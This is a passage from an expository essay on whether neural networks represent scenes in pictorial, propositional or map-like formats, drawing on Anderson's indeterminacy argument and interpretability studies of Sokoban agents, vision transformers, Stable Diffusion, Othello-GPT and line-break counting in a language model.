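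The function can also fail in the other direction. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird drew attention to descriptions that fit several spatial arrangements. Suppose someone hears that the plate and the fork are each to the right of the cup. The order could be cup, plate, fork or cup, fork, plate. Two formulas can store this description without specifying the order, but a single grid has to specify it. If the fork goes last, the grid is the same one the system would have formed from the description that the plate is between the cup and the fork. Two different descriptions then have the same representation, so the proof doesn't apply. The system can't distinguish what it was told from what it filled in, and a question about the fork and the plate might expose this.

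A defender of pictures could say that the system stores both grids with a label meaning "one of these". Anderson allowed labels of this kind in the picture theory he defended as coherent. That theory stored word strings alongside pictures, and could link two pictures with the word "beside" without specifying left or right. But the label is not part of any picture, so a system that needs it is not purely pictorial.

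Other replies appeal to simplicity. Kosslyn and colleagues agreed that one could explain the rotation results without images, but they dismissed such explanations as ad hoc "Rube Goldberg" models that had not led anyone to predict new results. Anderson had already argued in his 1978 paper that image theorists often just intuited their predictions, and that the predictions they did derive depended on assumptions about process. He was right, but a successful prediction is still a reason to prefer the representation-process pair that produced it to one built afterwards to match.

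Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might at least show how many formats there are. Simplicity favours a single propositional format, with one set of laws for everything people remember, while efficiency favours several formats. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists, and a later version, INTERLISP, added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some jobs. By analogy, Anderson found it quite compelling that people would have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. If a system never slowed down in the odd way that the list model did, this would be evidence for a specialised format, but it would not show that the format is a picture.

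### Does complete access solve the problem?

Anderson made an exception to his conclusion for "decisive physiological data". He thought it would be unreasonable to go on doubting if someone opened a brain and found a grid on its surface in the shape of the object, but he considered this unlikely.

Researchers already have complete access to the internals of artificial networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin by imagining this kind of access to brains. They note that many philosophers and scientists have thought it would still leave us far from understanding cognition.

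Because a network's operations are known, part of Anderson's problem goes away. Nobody can save a theory about the network by assuming that its operations run faster than they seem to. But the cells of a grid or the arguments of a formula aren't labeled. To find them, researchers have to choose a map φ from the network's activations to the variables of the algorithm they think it uses, and this brings back Anderson's f. When they swap part of an activation, they apply φ, exchange some of the resulting numbers and apply φ⁻¹, much as T\* translates, transforms and translates back. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general rule in modern terms. If we redescribe a causal model one-to-one and translate the interventions along with it, we get an equivalent causal model. So intervening doesn't remove the problem by itself.

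Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with the task of deciding, for two pairs of objects, whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. One circuit works out whether each pair matches (b₁ and b₂), then compares the results. Another works out whether the first pair matches (d₁) and computes the final answer (d₂) directly from all four objects. The second circuit has no separate state for whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal, so a one-to-one map turns the second circuit into the first.

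The two circuits require different interventions. An experimenter can change b₁ alone in the first circuit by setting one number. To make the equivalent change in the second, the experimenter has to set d₁ and replace the rule for d₂ with a new one that uses only the second pair. It would be strange to say that the second circuit had represented the second pair all along.

### Maps that fit almost anything

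A 3×3 grid has 512 possible states. We could number them in random order, so that the L is 318 and the turned L is 27. T\* would then be a table with 512 entries, one of which sends 318 to 27. The table behaves exactly as the grid does, although no part of the number 318 stands for the L's foot. Someone who found these numbers in a network could use the numbering in reverse to turn them back into grids and claim that the network contained pictures, but the pictures would come from the numbering.

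Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar holds for neural networks in general. If researchers may use any one-to-one map, they can align any network with any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
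- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions about activations and outputs are the strongest, and Sutter and colleagues accept that they can fail. They show that the assumption about activations almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding. The proof works because when different inputs produce different activations, the activations preserve all the information about the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can rearrange that information in any way.

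The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, maps that only rotated the activations did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Non-linear maps, themselves small neural networks, did almost perfectly in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map produced the predicted answer in over 80 per cent of swaps.

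The experiments also covered language models from the Pythia family. In one example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training.

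However, an algorithm that copies the first object in the task with two pairs stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were not powerful enough. Maps trained on one set of names also failed when tested on another. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples instead of a general rule. But the learned maps did work on new examples with familiar names, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

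### Why restrict the map?

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotations are one kind of linear map. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely than non-linear ones did. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

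There is a good practical reason to require a linear map. In many networks, the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so whatever a linear map can extract is immediately available to that layer. On the task with two pairs of objects, the non-linear map had ten layers, while the network it was supposed to explain had three. The network cannot use a picture in its next step if that picture only appears after ten more layers of processing.

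Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on prediction. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which threatened to trivialize the claim that a physical system runs a program. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is very complicated, because the map still lets researchers control the network in principle. But they don't think every such claim explains much. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. An explanation of a network should support similar predictions, and they cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

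The L example illustrates the same point. Someone who has learned to replace (r, c) with (c, 4 − r) can rotate all 512 shapes, but learning 400 entries of the random table is no help with the other 112.

The right map need not be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of an activation stores which symbol occurred and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) connects linear structure with how well probes generalise, but finds that real networks rarely have the perfect linear structure that simple theories predict. Researchers can also add other restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot magnify activations, which stops a map from turning a small difference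 into a large one.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first, g, is −2 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 2 if it is a woman, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. For "the man" the activation is (−2, −1) and for "the woman" it is (2, −1), so both get a singular verb.

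Now apply a linear map that replaces these numbers with g + n and n − g. "The man" becomes (−3, 1) and "the woman" becomes (1, −3). If we replace the man's first number with the woman's, his activation becomes (1, 1). In the original numbers this is g = 0 and n = 1, so the verb is now plural. It looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the network contains no such connection. The effect appears because the map mixes g, which detects gender, with n, which controls the verb.

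This simplifies a thought experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues in *Parasite Features* (2026). Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found the effect in a real language model. They also proved that even rotations can produce it under stricter conditions.

They also found a case that could easily have misled researchers. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model could plausibly do the same. Using the linear map, the researchers found two directions in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to do this. Swapping along one of them could remove the carried one and change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers deleted both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of additions right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using them, but not proof, because networks can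 sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Linear maps can similarly mislead researchers about format. Suppose a single unit is 1 when a standard cup is to the left of a standard plate and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder can multiply the unit's output by forty stored weights to produce the whole cup grid. To find out whether the network itself has a grid, researchers would have to test a wider cup or a bigger gap, since the unit's output doesn't encode width or distance.

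### Which tests of format survive?

Anderson's theorem leaves room for tests on a network's internal states if researchers choose a simple map in advance and check that it works on new scenes. They also need to check that the network uses what the map finds. The two formats then lead to different expectations:

| Test | Single grid | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does each part of the state represent a part of the scene? | Yes | No, because LEFT-OF does not |
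| Does the state have to fix irrelevant details? | Yes, including size and distance | No |
| Do transformations pass through intermediate states? | They can | They can |
| Can the system recombine the parts? | It can move blocks of cells | It can exchange arguments or replace the relation |
| Can the state leave a relation open or deny it? | No | Yes |

For the first test, researchers could replace only the part of an activation that seems to represent the cup's left wall. If the state is a grid, later layers should respond as if only the wall had changed. That result would favour a picture, but only if neighbouring parts of the state also represent neighbouring parts of the scene. Without that second condition, a list of statements about the wall, the base and the plate could also pass the test.

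Details irrelevant to the task provide a cleaner contrast. A network's activations may carry information about the cup's size even if its task is only to say which object is on the left, but the size could be a separate item in a description. A better test is whether researchers can remove the size and leave the left-right relation intact. They can do this in a formula but not in a grid, because the cells that put the cup on the left also give it a width.

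Intermediate states are weaker evidence for a picture than the history of mental rotation might suggest. If a network's activations represented a letter at 10 degrees, then 20, then 30, this would show that the network rotates the letter gradually, but it could do so by changing the angles in Anderson's propositions. A network could also rotate a grid in a single step, so the absence of intermediate states wouldn't rule out a picture.

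Recombination is informative if researchers look at which parts the system can exchange. They can produce a new scene by moving the cup's cells to the other side of the plate in a grid, or by swapping the arguments of LEFT-OF(cup, plate) in a formula. With the formula, they should also be able to replace LEFT-OF with HEAVIER-THAN and keep the same representations of the cup and the plate. They can't do this with the grid because it has no separate part for the relation.

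The last test is the hardest for a picture to pass. Researchers could tell a network that the plate and the fork are both to the right of the cup, or that the cup is *not* to the left of the plate, then check whether its internal state specifies one arrangement and whether later layers use it. A state that stays neutral is not a single grid, though the network could be using several grids with a label. A state that specifies one arrangement is some evidence for a grid, but a system that uses formulas could also pick an arrangement and store it as another formula. To tell these apart, researchers could try to delete the fork's position relative to the plate while keeping both objects to the right of the cup.

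## Do vision and game-playing networks contain anything like a picture?

The easiest place to look for a picture is a convolutional network, because its designers built grids into it. The network slides small blocks of weights, called filters, over an image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds up the results. It stores the sums in a new grid, called a feature map, arranged like the positions they came from.

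Suppose a filter is two cells tall and one cell wide. It adds the two cells, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero, so it outputs 1 only where one filled cell stands on another. Sliding it over the cup and the plate (left) gives the feature map on the right:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
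1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
```

The map keeps the cup's walls and leaves out the plate. It passes Kosslyn's test because each 1 represents a piece of wall and neighbouring cells represent neighbouring places. It also meets his condition that later processes treat the numbers as a grid, because the next layer's filters combine neighbouring cells. If we shuffled the cells, the filters would combine the wrong ones.

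The picture gets coarser in later layers. Many networks use pooling, which replaces a block of cells with one number, such as the largest value in the block. If we pool the left five columns of the feature map and then the right five, we get 1 and 0. This still places a wall on the left, but it no longer shows that there are two walls or how tall they are. Pooling the whole map leaves a single 1, which shows only that there is a wall somewhere. Each cell in a later layer also depends on more of the image. A 3×3 filter applied to the output of another 3×3 filter covers a 5×5 area, and a third covers 7×7. A cell in a late layer might represent a whole cup near the middle of the image, without separate parts for its walls.

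Some networks end with layers in which every unit has its own weight for every cell. If we shuffled the cells before such a layer and shuffled its weights to match, the network would give the same answers. A researcher could still draw the activation as a grid, but the layer doesn't use the grid's layout.

### A puzzle player that plans on a grid

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two studies looked inside convolutional networks that had learned the game by trial and error. These networks run their layers several times before each move, which gives them time to plan.

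Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to predict whether a puzzle-playing network would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. One probe received only the activations at that square's position. Another received the surrounding 3×3 block and did hardly any better. When the probes received the puzzle itself instead of the activations, the larger block helped a lot. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square at that square's position.

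*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how the network uses these positions. The network has 96 channels, each a grid the same shape as the puzzle. In a "push right" channel, a high value at a square means a box there will go right. A 3×3 filter then raises the value of the next square to the right, extending the path by one step. Other filters extend paths backwards from the targets or turn corners. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets another route emerge.

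Taufeeque and colleagues tested these channels by clearing what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Clearing the 59 channels that held paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To control for the larger number of path channels, they cleared a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers made the path-extending filters 1.4 times stronger.

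That last result is especially good evidence that the network uses the layout. A filter that moves a path one square to the right works anywhere, whereas a list of separate facts about 100 squares would not help with the other 1,500.

The grids show where boxes will go, not what anything looks like, so they resemble a floor plan with arrows more than a photograph. They are also limited in a way we would expect of a picture, because a single arrow can't show two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in a separate "long-term" channel until the earlier one is over.

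The layout disappears just before the network moves. Four channels collect the next action and spread it over all the squares, so that every position carries the same information, such as "up". The final layers read the move from these channels. Editing the channels changed the move as intended in 99.7 per cent of cases.

The Sokoban-playing network is the strongest case for a picture-like format that a network itself uses. But its designers built in the grid, and training determined only what the network put in it, so this case doesn't show that a network would develop a grid on its own.

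### Do image patches stay in place?

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. According to *Thicker and Quicker* (2025), a standard image of 224×224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network adds one more list, the class token (CLS), which gathers information about the whole image.

Attention does not depend on the order of the patches, so the network adds numbers marking its position to each patch. If we shuffled the patches after this step, the class token would come out the same. The patches are like jigsaw pieces with their positions written on the back. A convolutional layer has to combine neighbours, but a transformer does so only if it has learned to use the position numbers.

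Some patches keep positional information. The method in *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) selected nearly half of its patches from the left and right edges, and it still favoured the edges when the images had no features. According to the paper, this is because these patches mark where the rows begin and end.

A patch's activation may no longer represent its own part of the image. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) measured how similar each patch's activation was to those of its eight neighbours. High similarity could mean that nearby patches share local detail, or that all the patches have become the same, so the paper also compared each patch with the class token. In a standard vision transformer, the patches gradually lost their local information and became more like the class token. The paper's modified network kept neighbouring patches more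 similar to each other without this effect. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces much of the growing similarity to the attention layers.

Spatial detail is lost unevenly across the image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes earlier work which found that very large models store information about the whole image in patches that otherwise contain little of interest. *PAINT* (2025) gives the example of a bird photograph, where early layers represent the eyes, beak and feathers in their places, while deeper layers use background patches to gather information about the bird's species and what it is doing.

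A researcher can always display the 196 activations as a coloured 14×14 grid. This grid passes the part-to-part test fairly well in the early layers, but in deeper layers a bright cell in the sky may represent the bird. One remedy is to give the network extra "register" tokens, which belong to no patch, where it can store global information instead. To show that later layers use the layout, researchers would have to change the position labels and check whether the network then treats different patches as neighbours.

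### Depth in an image generator

Stable Diffusion generates images from text by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, studied its first version, which was trained without explicit information about depth. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept 617 that were suitable. Other programs marked the main object in each image and estimated how far away everything was. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict both from Stable Diffusion's activations.

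The probe's design matters for the question of format because the probe used the same weights at every position in the activation grid, so it could not learn where objects usually are. If its predictions formed the outline of a chair, that outline came from how the network had arranged its activations.

The overlap between the predicted and actual outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.85 at the last step, against at most 0.30 for a generator with random weights. The outline appeared as early as the second step, when the image still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a probe found the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while a program that estimates depth from the image itself did not find it until step 11.

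Chen and colleagues then tried to move an object by shifting its outline and adjusting the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the new outline. They kept the text prompt and the starting noise the same. The object in the finished image moved too, with a median overlap of 0.69 with the new outline, compared with 0.46 without the adjustment. Shifting the depth map also worked, though again imperfectly.

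This is much like moving the cup's block of cells across the grid. The later layers turn positions in the activation into positions in the image, so the network uses the layout. The researchers found less depth information in the convolutional layers than in the attention layers, which can compare distant parts of the scene. A value at one position can therefore depend on the whole scene and still represent the depth at that position.

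These results come from a 2022 model. A later version of Stable Diffusion can take a depth map as input, so finding depth inside it would be less surprising. Many newer generators are transformers with no convolutional layers in their main network, and the representations of some patches may stop matching their locations in the image, as happens in vision transformers.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a more puzzling case, because it has no grid and never receives an image. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this transformer to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the names of the squares where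 players had placed discs, such as "D3", without the rules or any indication that D3 is next to D4.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Simple memorisation does not explain this, since the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

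Researchers trained probes to read from a game-playing network's activations whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a different colour on one square. If the network used this information, it should predict the moves legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the network made an average of 2.68 wrong predictions per case without the change and 0.12 with it. The changes worked even when the altered board could never occur in a real game.

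Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as "black" or "white". Linear probes trained on these labels were up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

Whether a linear probe works can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read *m* or *t* if each has its own direction, but it can't multiply them to get the colour. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also worked on a network with a single layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models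 in Simple Transformers* (2023).

Editing also became simpler. To change a disc from the opponent's to the model's, Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" direction for that square, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

### A board or 64 statements?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow outside a window that can hear the moves but not see the board. If the crow starts calling out legal moves, you may conclude that it is keeping track of the game. If you then inspect its perch, you might find eight rows of seeds laid out like the board, or 64 knots on a string, one for each square. Either would let the crow call out legal moves.

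The probe results don't show whether the network's representation is pictorial or propositional. The probes give one result for each square, and we can treat these results as a picture with 64 cells or as a list of statements such as MINE(D3) and EMPTY(C4). Researchers choose to arrange them in an 8×8 square when they display them. Single-square edits don't settle the question either, since we can describe each edit as repainting one cell or replacing one statement.

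There is some evidence of a board-like arrangement inside the network. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had learned and connected those for neighbouring squares, and the result looked roughly like a board. However, a network with random weights also gave a jumbled version of the grid, so some of the pattern does not come from what the network learned.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, made a more careful comparison. An ordinary set of linear probes needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Their probe instead learns a vector *r* for each square and a vector *f* for each label. It turns the network's activation into a table of numbers *B* and calculates a score for each combination:

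score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

This probe was 99 per cent accurate with only 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. "Mine" has the same vector on every square, so MINE(D3) and MINE(F5) seem to share a part, as they would in a propositional format. But a picture can also reuse a part, as when a painter uses the same black paint across a canvas, so separating places from labels is compatible with both readings.

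For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares whose vectors were closest to its own. About 60 per cent of these were its neighbours on the board, and most of the rest were in the same row, column or diagonal. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent.

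So the network seems to encode something about the board's geometry. It could only have learned this from the moves, in which squares on the same line affect one another. But the similarity could be a by-product of learning which squares interact, and perhaps no later layer uses it. Lee and colleagues state that they do not claim the network uses the separate vectors they found.

### Does the network use the layout or local rules?

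In Sokoban, the same filters work all over the board, but Othello-GPT seems to work differently. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does not do the same for a matching pattern elsewhere on the board.

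Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically, by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next on the diagonal holds an opponent's piece and the one after that holds the player's own. Short rules worked well for predicting the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with 7.9 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal.

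These neurons respond to the states of particular squares, which is like looking up three entries in a list. The neuron's weights already specify three squares that lie on a diagonal, so it doesn't have to move along the diagonal to find them. This counts against the pictorial reading, although about half of the neurons in the layer do not fit such rules. Singh and colleagues also mention other work that found disc-flipping circuits that are not rule-based.

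Critics go further, arguing that such networks rely on local shortcuts instead of a proper model of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello and then on small new tasks in which every board had a random label. A network that uses a model of the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703, and one that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.708. When they trained networks to output the whole board, even the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. They concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

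*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Vafa and others, which found a similar problem in a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts in the version trained on random games. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. They suggested that it uses simpler methods near the end, when most squares are full. But it still used its internal board late in the game, since editing that board changed its predictions, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

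This is the best reply to the criticism, at least as it applies to that version. Local rules and a record of the board are compatible, because the rules need something to operate on. Vafa and colleagues tested how networks learn new tasks, and a network may use a record of the board for its original task without relying on it when it learns another. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, but this adds less because they did not test whether the network uses that information.

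Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it, but nobody has shown that it uses the record's spatial layout. On present evidence, the record is more like 64 labelled entries, one for each square, than a picture. Whether the entries are propositions depends on whether the network can use the square and the label separately, and that is also unknown.

Researchers could test the pictorial reading by changing the vectors for the squares so that neighbours are no longer similar, while keeping every square readable. If the network still produced the same legal moves, it would not be using that similarity. They could also look for a component that performs the same operation all over the board, as the Sokoban filters do.

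Researchers could test the propositional reading by hiding some of the moves. The full list of moves always determines the whole board, so the network currently never has to represent an undetermined square. Suppose the visible moves showed that exactly one of D3 and C4 was "mine", but not which. A single board would have to show a particular one as "mine", and 64 separate probabilities could give each of the two squares a half without ruling out that both were "mine". To use the fact that exactly one was "mine" reliably, a network would need something more than a board, such as a statement that connects the two squares or a set of alternative boards.

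## Are maps, magnitudes and vectors a third kind?

Some philosophers would say Othello-GPT's record of the board need not be a picture or a set of statements. Many of them think inner states often work like maps. Others think networks have their own kind of representation, because they spread each item over many units and use each unit for many items.

### How a city map works

On a map with a scale of one centimetre to 100 metres, the museum is 3 centimetres from the station and the stadium is 7. A visitor at the station can compare the two lengths and walk to the nearer place. This works because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground:

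distance on paper = distance on the ground / 10,000

If the printer had swapped the museum and the stadium, the visitor would have set off for the one further away.

Philosophers call such a map a structural representation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the mirroring as a pairing of things inside a system with things outside it, so that relations among the inner things preserve a pattern of relations among the outer ones. Williams also quotes three conditions from Lee and Calder (2023): the system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles the things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

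The best-known example in an animal is the rat's place cells. Each fires most when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for adjacent spots tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connections reflects how close the places are, even if the cells are not next to each other in the brain. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the rat stands still, using the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

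A paper map passes Kosslyn's test for pictures fairly well, but structural representation is a broader category that also covers non-spatial relations, such as rank or cause, and simple magnitudes. The liquid in a thermometer represents temperature because a higher column corresponds to a higher temperature, although no part of the column stands for a part of anything. Structural representations are easier to distinguish from sentences. Moving a museum a centimetre on a map changes the location represented, whereas printing "cup" and "plate" further apart in LEFT-OF(cup, plate) doesn't change what the formula represents.

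### Resemblance is cheap

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know the physical world only through its structure. The same problem affects structural representation. Suppose a unit in a network has four possible outputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we pair them in that order with Oslo, Lima, Delhi and Cairo. We can define a relation S that one city bears to another whenever the first city's number is smaller than the second's. The order of the outputs mirrors S exactly.

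We could do this with any four objects. Given a relation R among the internal states and any one-to-one pairing g, we can define S so that

S(g(a), g(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

A matching structure therefore exists in every collection of the right size, so if we know only that a network mirrors "some" relation among four cities, all we know about the cities is that there are four. A similar problem arises with complicated maps between networks and algorithms, where the match can come entirely from the map.

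It helps to insist on a relation we already cared about, such as distance, but a match could still be a coincidence. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match those between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

The usual answer is that the system has to exploit the resemblance. Williams splits this into two requirements. First, later processing must respond to the internal relation. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might mirror something in the environment, but they would fail this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Second, as in Shea's theory, the resemblance must help to explain the system's success.

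*Representation in large language models* argues that representation should not be tied to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, but still has a map. That seems right, and it is compatible with the main idea, since we can predict where the person will end up from the map and the way they hold it. The resemblance has to help explain the system's behaviour, including its mistakes.

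### Places, colours and days of the week

Researchers have found many such resemblances in language models. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who gave models such as BERT the names of colours and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour scheme. The names of similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was statistically significant but modest.

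In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict where places are and when events happened from the activations of the Llama 2 and Pythia models. The activations for events were ordered by date along a particular direction, and they found something similar for places. This was striking because the models had learned only from text. But if the probes can read a latitude and longitude for each city, the model could still be more like a gazetteer, which lists coordinates, than a map. To show that it has a map, researchers would need to find something in the model that uses the relations between places.

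Chen, Gan and colleagues took a step in this direction in *More than Correlation* (2023), which Williams also discusses, by pushing the activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its real coordinates. Pushing them away made two small language models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. The coordinates therefore seem to matter, although a model could look up a country from a city's coordinates without comparing the city with any other.

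A study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provides better evidence that models use a relation. When a language model had to name the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector (a list of numbers) that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector as the model was about to name a different country, it often named that country's capital instead, such as Beijing for China. In other cases the capital only moved up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect. The successes resemble following the direction "two streets north" from different places on a map, but the vector could also work as an instruction to name a capital. Williams accepts that it is speculative to suppose the model measures the step from "France" to "Paris" and repeats it from "Poland".

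A relation can also determine the shape of an entire arrangement. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits questions such as which day comes four days after Saturday. If the days were points on a line, with Monday at 0 and Saturday at 5, adding four would give 9, beyond the end of the week. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and four turns from Saturday lead to Wednesday. Moving around the circle corresponds to counting days, although no part of it looks like a calendar. The researchers also intervened on the circle and found that models used it to answer questions of this kind.

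### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of how a network uses such a shape. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a maximum line width, such as old emails and court rulings. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are on the current line and determine whether the next word will fit, even though it receives only tokens, which don't come with a character count. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks in the correct places with high probability by the third line.

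Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions, which captured 95 per cent of the variance among them. A linear probe also predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count as a position on a straight line.

The curve is useful because attention heads compare things by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. If the model stored the count i and the line width k as single numbers, the head's score would be proportional to i × k. A line with 45 characters out of 50 would then get half the score of one with 45 out of 100 (2,250 versus 4,500), although the shorter line is the one about to end.

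Suppose instead that the model placed the counts around a circle, 2 degrees apart, placed the widths around it in the same way, and had the head turn the widths back by 10 degrees. The score would then be

score = cos(2 × (i − k + 5)°)

This is highest when the line is five characters short of full, whatever the line's width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart, but the principle is similar. Before the head's matrices act, the directions for a count and the matching width have a similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the directions for a count and a slightly larger width have a similarity of almost 1. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17.

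The researchers tested the count in two ways. When they deleted the part of the activation that contained the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also edited the count in a sentence where the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word was "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for a different count *c*:

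new activation = old activation − average(42) + average(*c*)

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

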